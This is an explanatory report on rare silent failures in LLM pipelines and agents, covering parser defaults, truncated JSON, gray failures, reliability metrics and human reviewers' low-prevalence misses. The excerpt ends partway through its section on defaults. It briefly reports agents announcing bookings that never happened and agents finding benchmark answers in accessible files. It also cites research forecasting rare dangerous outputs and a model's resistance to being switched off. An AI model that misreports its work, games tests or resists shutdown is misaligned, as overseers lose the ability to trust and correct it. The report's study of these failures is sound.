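# Rare silent failures in AI systems that mostly work

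## What counts as a silent failure

A silent failure is a wrong or missing result that reaches its user with no error signal to anyone who could act on it. The program keeps running, and its output looks normal. In a loud failure, the program stops or sends a signal that reaches someone able to act. Engineers knew of silent failures in hardware and cloud services long before chatbots existed. The problem is somewhat worse in software built around large language models (LLMs), which generate text in answer to a prompt, because an LLM writes equally fluent text from good data and bad.

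### One lost complaint

Suppose a shop uses a language model to sort its customers' messages, so that complaints go to a member of staff and everything else goes to an archive. A customer sends four rambling paragraphs about a leaking kettle. In the first step, prompt assembly, the program inserts the message into a template that tells the model to reason about it and then end with a line that reads either "complaint" or "no complaint". In the next step, the model call, the program sends the prompt to the model's provider with a cap on the length of the reply. The model reasons at length and reaches the cap before it writes the last line. The parser, the code that turns the reply into a value the rest of the program can use, finds no label and returns the default its programmer chose, "no complaint". A check confirms that this is one of the two permitted values. In the last step, delivery,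 the program writes the value to the customer's record and sends the message to the archive, so nobody follows up on the complaint.

That chain of software around the model is an LLM pipeline, and nothing in it crashed. The provider may even have marked the reply as incomplete. Anthropic's *Stop reasons and fallback*, a guide for programmers who use the AI company's Claude models, describes a field in every successful response that gives the reason the model stopped. The value "max_tokens" means that the reply reached the cap, but the response still counts as a success. Errors come separately, with codes such as 429 for too many requests or 500 for a server fault, so a program that checks only for errors will miss the incomplete reply.

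The shop could also have the model settle complaints by looking up the order, issuing the refund and writing to the customer. A model only produces text, so other code has to carry out each of these tool calls and return the results to it. That code is the harness, and a model running inside one is an agent. In *What makes a harness a harness*, de Macedo (2026) argues that a harness needs four things: a loop in which the model reasons, acts and observes the result; an interface to tools; management of the text that the model has in view; and at least one control that does not depend on the model following instructions. The sorting program has no loop, so it is a plain pipeline. The fourth condition is there because of a particular silent failure, in which an agent meets an obstacle and reports a success that never happened. In the flight-booking example from Anthropic's *Demystifying evals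 for AI agents*, the agent may end with "Your flight has been booked", but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database.

### Fault, error and failure

The terms for analysing the kettle case come from dependability engineering. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) defines a failure as the event in which the delivered service deviates from correct service, which is service that does what the system is for. An error is the part of the system's state that may lead to a failure. A fault is the known or supposed cause of an error, and it can lie dormant until some input activates it.

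The kettle case has two faults, the tight cap and the line of code that turns a missing label into "no complaint". Both lay dormant through every short message. The long message activated them and produced the error, which was first the half-finished reply in the program's memory and then the wrong label. The failure came when that label reached the record the staff rely on. In the same way, when one component in a pipeline fails, the next one receives an external fault.

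An error does not always cause a failure. If the long message had been a thank-you letter, the same half-finished reply and default would have produced the right label by luck. Most messages to a shop are presumably not complaints, so the default is usually right when it is used, and a fault like this can go unnoticed through a lot of casual testing.

Avižienis and colleagues also sort failures by whether the system's own checks detect them and warn the user. Failures that trigger a warning are signalled, and the rest are unsignalled. The checks themselves can fail by raising a false alarm or by missing a real failure. In this report, a silent failure is roughly what they call an unsignalled failure, but it also includes failures whose warning doesn't reach someone who can act on it. Avižienis and colleagues use "silent failure" differently, for a system that delivers no output at all. A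 "fail-silent" machine in that older sense stops its output instead of delivering wrong results, and its designers often want it to do so.

### Silent to whom?

Cloud engineers use the term "gray failure" for a failure that looks different depending on where it is observed from. Li and Huang (2024), in *Gray Failure*, a talk about experience at Microsoft's Azure cloud, argue that its key feature is differential observability, which means that the system's failure detectors may report no problem while the applications that use the system are malfunctioning. They attribute the major breakdowns in cloud services more to these subtle faults than to clean crashes. A cloud has ample spare resources to replace a failed part, but it can use them only if the failure is detected.

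*Capturing and Enhancing In Situ System Observability for Failure Detection* (Huang, Guo and colleagues, 2018) describes a failure in ZooKeeper, a program that coordinates the machines of a distributed system. These machines exchange heartbeats, short messages that show they are still running. In one live deployment, a temporary network problem and a software defect nearly froze a whole cluster. Clients could not write data, but the lead machine kept exchanging heartbeats with the others, so by that measure the cluster was healthy. The evidence of the failure was in Cassandra, a database that depended on ZooKeeper, where timed-out requests were piling up. Components in Cassandra's position usually handle such errors by retrying, resetting or using a stored result, and do not report them.

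Huang and colleagues therefore built Panorama, a tool that makes components report what they observe of one another. The team reproduced 15 real gray failures, and Panorama detected each one in under seven seconds. Existing detectors caught only one of the 15 within 300 seconds. So for this kind of failure, at least, some part of the system usually picked up signs of the problem.

That result carries over to LLM pipelines only in part. Cassandra's requests timed out, so there was an error to report. The staff who read "no complaint" see no error, because the value is well formed and plausible. Wu (2026), in *When Errors Become Narratives*, draws much the same contrast from 22 incidents in a personal-assistant agent that Wu runs. In a gray failure the detector gets too little signal, while a language model can give the human a false one. The incidents come from a single system with a single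 human operator, and Wu picked them because they had a silent phase, so they are better as examples than as statistics. The kettle's owner knows that nobody phoned, but the shop finds out only if she writes again, and her second message goes through the same pipeline.

### Rare and silent are different things

Rarity is about how often a failure happens, silence about who learns of it. All four combinations occur.

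| | Loud | Silent |
|---|---|---|
| **Rare** | One request in many thousands comes back with error 500; the program stops and alerts its operator | In Wu's system the model occasionally left out one line of its reply; every later field shifted by one place, and users got messages with a separator string in the title |
| **Constant** | A program has used up its quota, and every request comes back with error 429 | In Wu's system 67 automatic checks executed an empty piece of code, and passed, for months |

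Rarity and silence make failures hard to find in different ways. One good test is enough to find a silent failure that happens every time. Wu found the 67 empty checks by deliberately introducing a violation and seeing that a new check still passed. Finding a rare loud failure mostly takes patience, since each occurrence raises an alarm. To find a rare silent failure, somebody has to examine a great many results and be able to recognise a wrong one.

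Silent failures are not always rare. *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities* (2026) examined 1,030 records of runs by seven agent frameworks and confirmed 170 silent failures, about one for every six runs, in which the agents' code passed its tests but fell short on security. The tasks came from two datasets chosen for their relevance to security, so the rate is weak evidence about agents in general.

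### Hallucination, drift, deception and outage

Silent failure overlaps with hallucination, the term most readers will think of first. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) defines hallucinations as "plausible but false statements" that language models generate. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (Kim, Gal and colleagues, 2026) would restrict the term to confident errors because, unlike "I don't know", they give the reader no cue to check. Whether a failure is silent, however, depends on the whole system and the people around it, not just on the model's statement. If a later check catches the false statement and alerts the user, there is no silent failure. A silent failure can also happen without a hallucination, as in the kettle case, where ordinary code introduced the falsehood.

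The two can also be linked. In one of Wu's incidents, a logging bug filled a store of notes with HTTP error messages. A model assigned to find themes in the notes then wrote an analysis of a "Hugging Face platform crisis", and the system sent it to the user as a routine digest. Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, had no such crisis. Wu blames the system that fed the model polluted text. That seems mostly right, though the model would also have prevented the false report if it had pointed out the error messages.

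Drift is a slow change across many results, and a single result rarely reveals it. An older form is what Avižienis and colleagues call software aging, in which leaked memory or rounding errors build up until performance declines. Teams can catch drift by running the same tests continually and watching for a decline, as Anthropic recommends for agents. A silent failure may be fully present from the first day, and then the tests show no decline.

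Deception requires an intent to mislead. The programmer chose "no complaint" deliberately, probably to keep the program from stopping, but didn't intend to lose the complaint. Avižienis and colleagues call this a deliberate but non-malicious fault, and they observe that people often recognise such a decision as a fault only after something has failed. An agent's intent is harder to determine. An agent that announces a booking it never made may have misread a tool's reply, produced the sentence that seemed to satisfy the request, or conceivably aimed to mislead. The announcement reads the same in each case, but checking the database exposes the error whatever the explanation.

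A plain outage is not silent, because users notice that they are getting nothing. But missing results can be silent if nobody is waiting for them. Wu's system had a fully tested and deployed daily analysis job that never ran and so wrote no log, because the last step, adding a line to the scheduler, depended on someone remembering to do it.

### Three hard cases

The first case is an error in a log that nobody reads. A function in Wu's system looked for a file in three wrong places, then switched to a fallback, a second way of producing a result, which left out the filtering. It logged this, but nobody noticed the line, and the fallback ran for five days. Avižienis and colleagues would call the error detected, since a message indicated its presence, but by the definition used here the failure was silent because the message reached no one. If being able to read the log were enough to make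 a failure loud, almost every failure in a system with thorough logs would count as loud, including those that last for months. Huang and colleagues point out that engineers usually piece the logs together only during troubleshooting, which is too late. It is odd that under this definition identical code can fail loudly at one company and silently at another, depending on who reads what, but that is probably right for a term about signals.

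Some warnings reach a person who cannot interpret them. Wu's evening digest failed two days in a row with the message "HTTP 502: Bad Gateway". Calls to the main model provider had stopped after failures there, and daytime jobs had used up the backup's free quota. The backup's response contained the explanation, but three layers of software each dropped part of it. Wu counts this as a silent failure because no signal reached a human in a form that allowed action. That stretches the term, since the operator knew on the first evening that the digest had failed and needed a better error message rather than a better alarm. The failure would have been silent if the code had appeared only on the screen of a customer who had no way of reaching the operator. Wu's count of at least 28 silent failures and sub-events is therefore somewhat high by the narrower definition.

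The hardest case is a wrong answer that no component could have identified as wrong. *Trace Integrity for LLM Data Agents* (2026) gives the example of an agent whose database query runs cleanly but groups the data by the wrong key. If a manager asks for revenue per customer, for instance, the query might group sales by billing account. Even checking a sensible invariant (a property that every correct result must have) may not reveal the error, because the sales add up to the same total under either grouping. Wu's criterion excludes this case because it requires an error signal that exists somewhere and never arrives, and here there was no signal.

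The billing accounts case still counts as a silent failure. Avižienis and colleagues judge a failure by what the system is for, not by its written specification, and they accept that people may recognise some failures only by their consequences and that failures can be "subjective and disputable". *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (2026) treats a similar case as a failure in its own right, where a tool returns a well-formed reply with a success code but a wrong number. In the billing case, though, extra logging would not reveal the mistake. Finding it requires knowledge from outside the pipeline, perhaps from a test written for that very question or from a manager who remembers that the biggest customer has eleven accounts.

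## Why a high average says little about rare failures

Teams usually test a pipeline by running a set of tasks and reporting the share that came out right. A pipeline that scores 99% can still fail on two in five long jobs, fail every time for one customer, or make one rare mistake that does more harm than all its other mistakes together.

### Steps and repetitions

An agent that settles a complaint takes many steps, and often all of them have to go right. If each step succeeds 99% of the time, independently of the others, the agent finishes a fifty-step task with probability 0.99^50, or about 60%. To finish 99% of such tasks, it could make a mistake at only about one step in 5,000.

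Kahn (2026), in *AI agents are getting more capable, but reliability is lagging*, describes a chain of three medical AI tools. One read mammograms with 90% accuracy, another transcribed doctors' examinations with 85%, and a third made diagnoses with 97%. The chain scored 74%, which is almost exactly 0.90 × 0.85 × 0.97. Multiplying the accuracies is correct only if the tools err independently and every error spoils the diagnosis. Some errors, such as a misheard middle name, presumably wouldn't affect it.

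Real agents can do better or worse than this model predicts. Some notice and undo their mistakes, while others build on a wrong intermediate result. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) separates repeated exposure, where more steps mean more chances to fail, from contamination, where the agent retains and reuses an error, and from cascades, where one error causes several later ones. Multiplying probabilities covers only repeated exposure. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, add that agents built on the same model tend to fail together, so multiplying their separate reliabilities gives the wrong answer. In a chain, this overlap makes the overall success rate somewhat higher than multiplication predicts, but it also makes one agent less useful for checking another. Two independent checkers that each miss 10% of errors would together miss 1%, but if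 they have the same blind spots they could miss the full 10%.

Repeating a task makes at least one failure more likely, whatever the task's length. *τ-bench* (2024), a test in which agents handle simulated customer-service requests, introduced pass^k to measure the chance that all k attempts at a task succeed. The older measure, pass@k, is the chance that at least one of them does. It suits a programmer who can run ten attempts and keep one that passes the tests, but a customer gets only one attempt. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability 0.9, the chance that all eight attempts succeed is 0.9^8, or about 0.43.

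To estimate pass^k, a tester runs a task n times and calculates the share of all possible sets of k runs that contain only successes. If four of five runs succeed, for example, six of the ten possible pairs contain only successes, so the estimate of pass^2 is 0.6. The tester then averages the estimates across tasks.

That averaging makes a big difference because tasks are not equally hard. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 507 office tasks in areas such as retail, hotel booking and car insurance, with 20 attempts at each task. Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 66.50% of single attempts. If every task had those same odds, it would have got all 20 attempts right on about 0.03% of tasks, but it did so on 47.53%, or roughly 240 tasks. On the rest, its success rate averaged about 36%. Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B was only 15 points behind on single attempts, at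 51.70%, but its failures were spread over many more tasks. It solved 89.35% of the tasks at least once and just 10.93% every time, so on nearly four-fifths of them it sometimes succeeded and sometimes failed. The pattern is not new. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) cites an earlier result in which GPT-4o scored 61% on one attempt and 25% on all eight in τ-bench's retail tasks.

Li and colleagues graded each attempt by inspecting the final state of the simulated company's records. This was necessary because many failed runs took valid actions that changed those records and then ended without an error, so a log of error messages would not have revealed the failures.

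### What a clean test can rule out

Suppose a team runs 1,000 test requests and finds no failures. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of that result is (1 − p)^1000. To find the largest p that would still give a clean run at least a 5% chance, the team can solve (1 − p)^n = 0.05, where n is the number of requests. Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is about −p, so p is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

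| Clean tests in a row | Highest failure rate still plausible (95% bound) | Failures a day that this allows at a million requests |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 30,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 3,000 |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 300 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 1 |

The bound is only an upper limit, and the true failure rate may well be zero. It holds only if the tests are drawn independently from the same mix of requests that real users send, and if whoever reads the results recognises every failure. The shop's sorting program would pass ten thousand tests with short messages, but those tests would put no bound on its failure rate for long messages, such as the four paragraphs about a kettle.

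Comparing two versions is harder still. Suppose an update raises the failure rate from 1.0% to 1.5%, so that users suffer half as many failures again. In a test of 500 requests the team should expect five failures before the update and seven or eight after it, a difference that chance produces all the time. The standard formula for the number of trials in each arm is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

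where 1.96 corresponds to the usual 5% significance level and 0.84 to 80% power, which means an 80% chance of noticing a difference that is really there. With p₁ = 0.010 and p₂ = 0.015 the answer is roughly 7,700 trials of each version. For rates ten times smaller, 0.10% against 0.15%, it is about 78,000.

Running both versions of a system on the same tasks can reduce the number of tests needed to compare them. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) does this for agents that operate a computer. It labels a task as consistently solved if every repeated run succeeds, then applies McNemar's test, which ignores tasks whose label stayed the same and compares how many changed in each direction. This removes noise from differences in task difficulty. The comparison can't reveal failures on kinds of requests missing from the test set.

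### Who gets the failures, and what they cost

If 1% of requests fail at random and each user sends 100, the chance that a given user sees no failures is 0.99^100, or about 0.37, so about 63% of users see at least one. Most of those see one or two, and probably just try again. If the fault instead ruins every request from one account in every hundred, 99% of users have a perfect service and 1% have a useless one. The average success rate is 99% in both cases. A routing fault in Anthropic's Claude service in 2025 leaned towards the second pattern, because the router tended to send a misdirected user back to the same wrong servers.

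A test that looks thorough can also miss a concentrated fault. An engineer who sends 300 requests from a single account has about a 95% chance of triggering the scattered fault, but only a 1% chance of triggering the concentrated one. In the concentrated case, the 300 requests count as one trial, which is too few for the rule of three to give a useful bound.

Failures also differ in cost. Imagine two agents that each handle 99% of refund requests correctly. Every mistake by the first agent costs $2 in staff time, so its expected loss is 0.01 × $2, or two cents a request. The second makes the same $2 mistake in 99 out of 10,000 requests, and in one out of 10,000 it deletes order records, which costs $50,000. Its expected loss is 0.0099 × $2 + 0.0001 × $50,000, or about $5.02 a request, about 250 times as much. A test of 1,000 requests has slightly less than a 10% chance of including a deletion,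 so the two agents would most likely look the same.

### Measuring reliability apart from accuracy

In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026), Rabanser, Kapoor and four colleagues at Princeton tried to measure what average accuracy leaves out. They took four dimensions of reliability from industries such as aviation and nuclear power and divided them into twelve metrics. Consistency is whether an agent does the same thing when it repeats a task. Robustness is whether its performance holds up when a tool fails, a data format changes or a user rephrases the request. Predictability is whether its stated confidence matches its results. Safety is how often and how badly it breaks rules.

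The February 2026 preprint covered 14 models. The final version covers 15, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. The newest include GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. The agents attempted 165 tasks from GAIA, a benchmark for general assistants that involves web browsing and file handling, and 26 airline tasks from τ-bench. The team dropped the other 24 airline tasks because earlier researchers had found errors in them. Each agent tried each task five times. The team also paraphrased each instruction five ways, changed data formats, and made tools fail with a probability of 0.2.

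Over the 24 months of releases, accuracy rose steadily but reliability rose only a little, with moderate gains on τ-bench and hardly any on GAIA. Kahn, who wrote about the preprint, reports that reliability improved half as fast as accuracy on one benchmark and one-seventh as fast on the other. Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* publishes the scores. Accuracy ranges from 16.7% to 80.0%, while overall reliability, an average of consistency, predictability and robustness, ranges from 0.69 to 0.87. The least accurate agent scores 0.72 for consistency and the most accurate scores 0.77.

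"Half the pace" is a rough estimate, though. Accuracy is the share of tasks completed correctly, while the reliability score is an index that the researchers designed, so the two have different units. Resistance to tool failures was already close to its maximum for most models and could rise only a little. An agent that always fails is rated perfectly consistent, which raises the scores of weak models and makes progress look slower. Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that their choice of metrics is partly subjective, and they tested only one setup per benchmark.

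The finding about predictability is more relevant to silent failures. One component of predictability is discrimination, the chance that an agent reports more confidence in a task it got right than in one it got wrong. Guessing would score 0.5. The most accurate agent on the tracker gets four out of five answers right but scores only 0.54 on discrimination, so its reported confidence gives users almost no help in identifying the wrong answers.

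The preprint also contained a small silent failure. Its formula for outcome consistency gave a negative number whenever the five runs of a task disagreed, which the calculation replaced with 0. A task with four successes in five therefore scored 0, the same as one with three. Four readers spotted the mistake. The corrected formula is (2p − 1)², where p is the task's success rate, so four out of five now scores 0.36 and three out of five scores 0.04. The team also found that agents could look up some GAIA answers in an accessible file or on websites, and blocked access to both. The broad trend remained after both corrections.

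Rabanser and colleagues define risk as the probability of a violation times its expected severity, much as in the refund example. Two agents on the tracker have nearly equal accuracy, 79.0% and 80.0%, but the first broke a rule in about 6% of tasks and the second in about 1%. The first agent's violations were also worse on average, so the risks come to about 0.03 and 0.001. These figures probably still understate the effect of severity, because the scale gives a minor violation a weight of 0.25 and the most serious a weight of 1. A deleted database therefore counts as only four times as bad as a small slip, compared with 25,000 times as bad in the refund example.

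Rabanser and colleagues agree that a model that is always right is also consistent and predictable, but say no current model is near that point. Among models that sometimes fail, two agents with the same accuracy can be very different to work with. A developer can find the tasks and send them to a person if an agent fails on the same tenth every time, but a person has to look at everything if the agent fails on a different tenth each time. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites two systems that were 0.3 points apart in accuracy but needed human review of 39.2% and 29.6% of their work to reach the same reliability target of 76%.

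### Forecasting failures too rare to sample

By the rule of three, a team worried about a one-in-a-million failure needs three million clean tests. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) describes a way to learn more from a small test in which nothing went wrong. A model can answer the same prompt in many ways, so each prompt has some probability of producing the bad behaviour, which the paper calls its elicitation probability. Even in a clean test, some prompts may have a probability of one in a billion and others one in ten thousand. The pattern among the highest probabilities can help predict how high the worst prompt's probability will be in a much larger set of prompts.

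The extrapolation relies on extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, such as the highest flood in a century. Jones and colleagues convert each prompt's probability p into a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), which rises with p. Let S(ψ) be the share of prompts that score above ψ. For a broad family of distributions, once ψ is high enough, ln S(ψ) follows a straight line, aψ + b, where the slope a is negative. The researchers fit this line to the ten highest scores in the test, then set S equal to 1/n and solve for the score that only one prompt in n should exceed.

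The line means that if the worst prompt's probability is written as 10^−x, x shrinks by the same factor each time the number of prompts grows tenfold. Suppose the worst prompt in 100 has x = 6, a chance of one in a million, and the worst in 1,000 has x = 4, a chance of one in ten thousand. The factor is two-thirds, so the worst prompt in 10,000 should have x of about 2.7, and the worst in 100,000 about 1.8. That last value is a chance of about 1.7%, even though no prompt in the test had a chance above 0.01%.

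In their main experiment, Jones and colleagues forecast how likely Claude models of the 3 and 3.5 generations were to give out instructions for 19 dangerous substances. They used 100 to 1,000 test prompts to predict the worst result among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten 72% of the time, but the average error was 1.7 powers of ten, or a factor of about 50, so some misses must have been very large. The method underestimated the risk in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores. They also used multiple-choice questions to test for failures in ordinary use, such as a model resisting being switched off. The forecast probabilities in that test were off by 0.05 on average.

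All this assumes that later prompts come from the same distribution as the test prompts, which stops being true when a new group of customers arrives or a new feature is added. A line fitted to ten points is also sensitive to which prompts happened to be in the test, and the test may be too small to reach the straight part of the curve. Jones and colleagues checked forecasts over at most three orders of magnitude, while large services handle billions of requests. They expect the line to continue beyond the range they checked, which is plausible but untested.

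To measure a probability of one in a million with little compute, Jones and colleagues chose a particular harmful sentence and computed how likely the model was to write it. This doesn't work for a silent failure such as a wrong refund amount, which nobody can write down in advance. They also got good forecasts in a smaller experiment that sampled answers and searched them for a keyword, but that too requires knowing what to search for. And some faults in ordinary code have no tail to extrapolate. For example, a date routine that breaks only on 29 February has zero probability of failing in a test run on any other day.

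### People miss more when errors are rare

Many teams rely on people to catch what tests miss. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a survey of 86 deployed systems, 74% of which relied mainly on human evaluation. But people are bad at noticing rare events.

People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. In 2005, Wolfe and colleagues asked people to search displays for a target and varied how often one was present. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* recounts that the miss rate rose from 7% to 30% when the share of displays with a target fell from 50% to 1%. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* cites studies that found the same effect in trained radiologists and airport screeners. Their targets are rarer than most in the laboratory, with a prevalence well below 1%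 in cancer screening and baggage checks, according to *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026).

In many experiments, people who rarely find anything stop looking sooner, but shorter searches can't fully explain why they miss more. In *No stone unturned*, people rotated virtual cubes to look for a letter T attached to one side. They missed targets more often when 10% of trials had one than when 50% did, even though they spent just as long on the trials without a target. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) attributed their 60 participants' misses mainly to drifting attention. That would explain why instructions to be careful achieve so little. Wolfe's group later tried seven remedies, which *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reviews. Forcing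 people to respond more slowly didn't raise detection, and neither did having two people search together. Only bursts of frequent targets, with feedback, raised detection, but they also produced more false alarms, which are a serious drawback when real cases are rare.

Unlike someone searching a picture, someone checking an AI's answer has already been given a suggestion about what is true. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* isolates the effect of that suggestion. Participants classified images made up of dark and light cells, and a simulated AI gave wrong advice on one type of image. People without the AI misclassified about 4% of those images. People with it misclassified 35%, or 32% if the experimenters had warned them that the AI could err. The warning made more difference in the experiment's second phase, when the error rates were 24% without the warning and 15% with it.

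Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming*, used a real face-recognition program that was about 93% accurate. In their first experiment, 94 people judged whether pairs of photographs showed the same man. The program's advice improved their results overall, though as a group they never beat the program on its own. They did 19.3% better when the advice was right than when it was wrong, and with wrong advice they did worse than with no AI. Only 14 of the 192 pairs came with wrong advice, and faces the program gets wrong may also be hard for people, so misplaced trust may not explain the whole loss.

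Their second experiment is evidence against the idea that people miss mismatches simply because mismatches are rare. They varied the share of pairs that showed two different men, from 50% to 10% to 5%, and found no significant effect on accuracy. But 5% of a 40-pair block is only two pairs, so the test was weak. Kokje and colleagues also point out that an earlier face-matching study that did find the effect had told people after each decision whether they were right. Their own experiment didn't, and neither did two other studies that found no effect. People might learn to stop expecting mismatches partly because of feedback.

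*Looks Fine to Me* (2026) is the closest match to supervising an agent. People oversaw an agent's work, and some tasks contained a silent defect. Participants often expressed high confidence after missing one. They resolved 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a visibly failed task, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. The numbers are small, and the study calls this evidence suggestive. If the pattern is real, a visible failure makes people check more carefully, but one correct result is enough to undo that effect, and a system that mostly works produces many correct results. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, citing work with 36 people who oversaw a coding agent, attributes such misses to generic checks that were unlikely to expose the particular defect.

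Imperfect checking also weakens the rule of three. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts reviewed an AI's ratings of teaching videos and caught 44% of the errors planted by the researchers, from 29% of the smallest to 55% of the largest. If reviewers catch only a share r of failures, a review of n answers that finds no failures bounds the failure rate at about 3/(r × n). For 1,000 answers and r = 0.44, the bound is 0.68% instead of 0.3%, which allows up to about 6,800 failures in a million requests. The real r may be lower, because the planted errors were presumably more common than the failures of a system that is right 99.9% of the time.

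### Doesn't a higher average still mean fewer failures?

If a system does the same tasks in the same numbers, making its errors rarer still reduces how many go undetected, even if reviewers miss a larger share of them. In the low-prevalence figures, when targets appeared in 50% of displays, people missed 7% of them, or 3.5 per 100 displays. When targets appeared in 1% of displays, people missed 30% of them, or 0.3 per 100 displays. The number of undetected targets fell by a factor of more than ten, though the targets themselves had become fifty times rarer. The harm from inattention is also limited. If a system errs 1% of the time and its reviewers miss 30% of the errors, a new version that errs less than 0.3% of the time is an improvement even if nobody checks it.

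With older kinds of automation, people who have highly reliable aids are faster and more accurate than people with less reliable ones, according to *Decision-making efficiency with aided information*. An aid that is right less than about 70% to 75% of the time may be worse than none. *Transparent systems, opaque results* reports that people depend on good automation less than its reliability warrants. So it would be a mistake to choose a worse model in the hope that it will keep people alert.

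But the number and length of tasks also change. If a company automates ten times as many requests because the model has improved, halving the failure rate leaves it with five times as many failures. Longer tasks can also cancel the gain. An agent that fails at one step in 1,000 completes about 61% of 500-step tasks. An agent that fails at one step in 100 does roughly as well on 50-step tasks. Developers do give agents longer tasks as the agents improve. *Beyond pass@1* cites a finding by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, that the length of task a model completes half the time doubled every seven months from 2019 to 2024. A company may also respond to a good average by removing the human check, so that every remaining failure reaches a user.

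How much this matters depends on how quickly the last failures disappear. *New Paper*, a post by Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan about their study, considers the argument that unpredictable errors in 1% of cases may be tolerable. They answer that unsupervised, high-stakes work needs an accuracy of 99.9% to 99.999%, and they doubt that agents based on language models are on course for it. They concede that a straight line through their own data reaches perfect reliability in about three years. They don't expect that trend to hold, because they think each tenfold cut in failures will be about as hard as the one before, though this is a guess about engineering and could be wrong. Either way, by the rule of three, a team needs 3,000 runs without a failure to support a claim of 99.9%, and 300,000 to support 99.999%, with a check on each run that would have caught a failure.

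## Parsing fallbacks and silent defaults

Nobody reads 300,000 runs by hand, so most checks on a pipeline are code. Both the checks and the pipeline need a parser to turn the model's text into values a program can use, such as a number or a label. Dwivedi and Soni (2026), in *When Does Few-Shot Prompting Help?*, define the parser as a function φ that takes any string and returns either a permitted label or ⊥, a symbol for "no label found". A silent default is a preset value that replaces a missing one with no record of the substitution. The shop's program lost the kettle complaint this way when it replaced ⊥ with "no complaint". Its data then showed no difference between a message the model had judged harmless and one it had never finished judging.

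### Broken JSON that became a zero

Programmers often ask a model to reply in JSON, a text format that stores values under named keys inside nested braces. One missing brace makes the whole reply unreadable. Models do leave out braces and commas, so some parsers have a repair step that guesses what the text should have been.

Gorelik's post *When your LLM pipeline silently returns zero* (2026) describes a failure involving a repair step in Loud Camel, a tool that helps academics promote their research. A daily scan scored a couple of dozen items for a user and reported that none was relevant. In fact, the model had reached its token cap in the middle of a string, and the repair step had then put every key and value it could find, at any depth, into one flat object.

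Suppose the reply broke off like this:

`{"item-1": {"score": 8, "reason": "same topic"}, "item-2": {"score": 3, "rea`

A repair of that kind could produce this:

`{"score": 3, "reason": "same topic"}`

The repaired object has lost the item names, and its one remaining entry combines the second item's score with the first item's reason. The next part of the program looks for "item-1", doesn't find it and uses a score of 0, then does the same for every other item. Every type check passes because the object is valid and 0 is a legitimate score.

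The failure stayed silent because two faults combined. The parser could have reported an unreadable reply without the repair step, and the missing names would have caused an error if there had been no default. A second part of Loud Camel failed in the same way two days later, and a third the day after that. Gorelik calls the episode a four-day silent outage. This is one developer's account of one product, but the mechanism is simple to reproduce.

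Under a rule Gorelik proposes, a parser may return either nothing or the complete items before the break when a list is truncated. When an object is truncated, the parser may return only the complete outer keys and must never move inner keys up a level. Returning part of a list is risky because if 20 of 24 items arrive and the program gives the other four a zero, the scan looks more normal than an empty one would. To address this, Gorelik also proposes that the code using the result should compare the returned keys with the ones it asked for and log a warning such as "scored 0 of N items, response shape unexpected".

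### Reading by position

In Wu's system, the parser that put separator strings into titles read the model's reply three lines at a time. If each item should consist of a link, a title and a row of dashes, the parser takes lines 2, 5 and 8 as the titles. If the model leaves out the first link but writes every other line correctly, all the later lines move up by one, and the parser records a row of dashes as the title of every item.

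Wu's remedy is to identify each value by a key, not by its position. If every line begins with a marker such as "title:" or the item's number, a missing line affects only one field of one item. Wu made this a rule for the whole system and wrote a scanner to search the code for violations.

Users of Wu's system could see the dashes, but shifted labels are harder to notice when every label is plausible. In *JudgeSense*, Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026) tested language models as judges, which grade other models' output. In one condition they sent the items in batches of fifty, and one batch came back eight labels short. They rejected it and sent it again, because every label after a gap would have been matched to the wrong item. If they had accepted it, the file would have contained only ordinary verdicts, many of them attached to the wrong items.

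### Errors caught and discarded

When a line of code fails, many programming languages raise an exception, which stops the program unless other code catches it. Catching exceptions is sensible when the handler deals with one expected problem, such as a lost connection, but a broad handler catches everything, including the programmer's own mistakes. *AIRA* (Parris, 2026) gives the example of a function that tries to save some data. If the save fails, the function logs a warning but returns the same "ok" status as when the save works, so the rest of the program carries on as if the data were there.

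In Wu's system, an automated tool added a line to eight scripts but left out the import it needed, so the line failed in all eight. The scripts had a guard that failed open (it let work through when a check could not run), so all eight skipped the new check and continued. Wu had fixed the same omission in a single script two days earlier.

In another of Wu's incidents, the code that summarised an audit counted only checks with the status "fail". Checks that crashed had the status "error", so the code ignored them and reported that all invariants held, even if a crashed check would otherwise have failed.

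### What a default does to a measurement

A default does the most damage when the missing values are related to what the team is trying to measure. Suppose a team has a classifier label 10,000 outputs from a model as safe or unsafe. Unknown to the team, 100 are unsafe. The classifier is right whenever the parser can read its verdict, but the verdict is unreadable for 2% of the safe outputs and 40% of the unsafe ones, or 198 + 40 = 238 in total. The parser has read 97.6% of all the verdicts but found only 60 of the 100 unsafe outputs.

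The right-hand column below shows what the team would have reported if the same 238 failures had been spread evenly, at 2.38% of each group.

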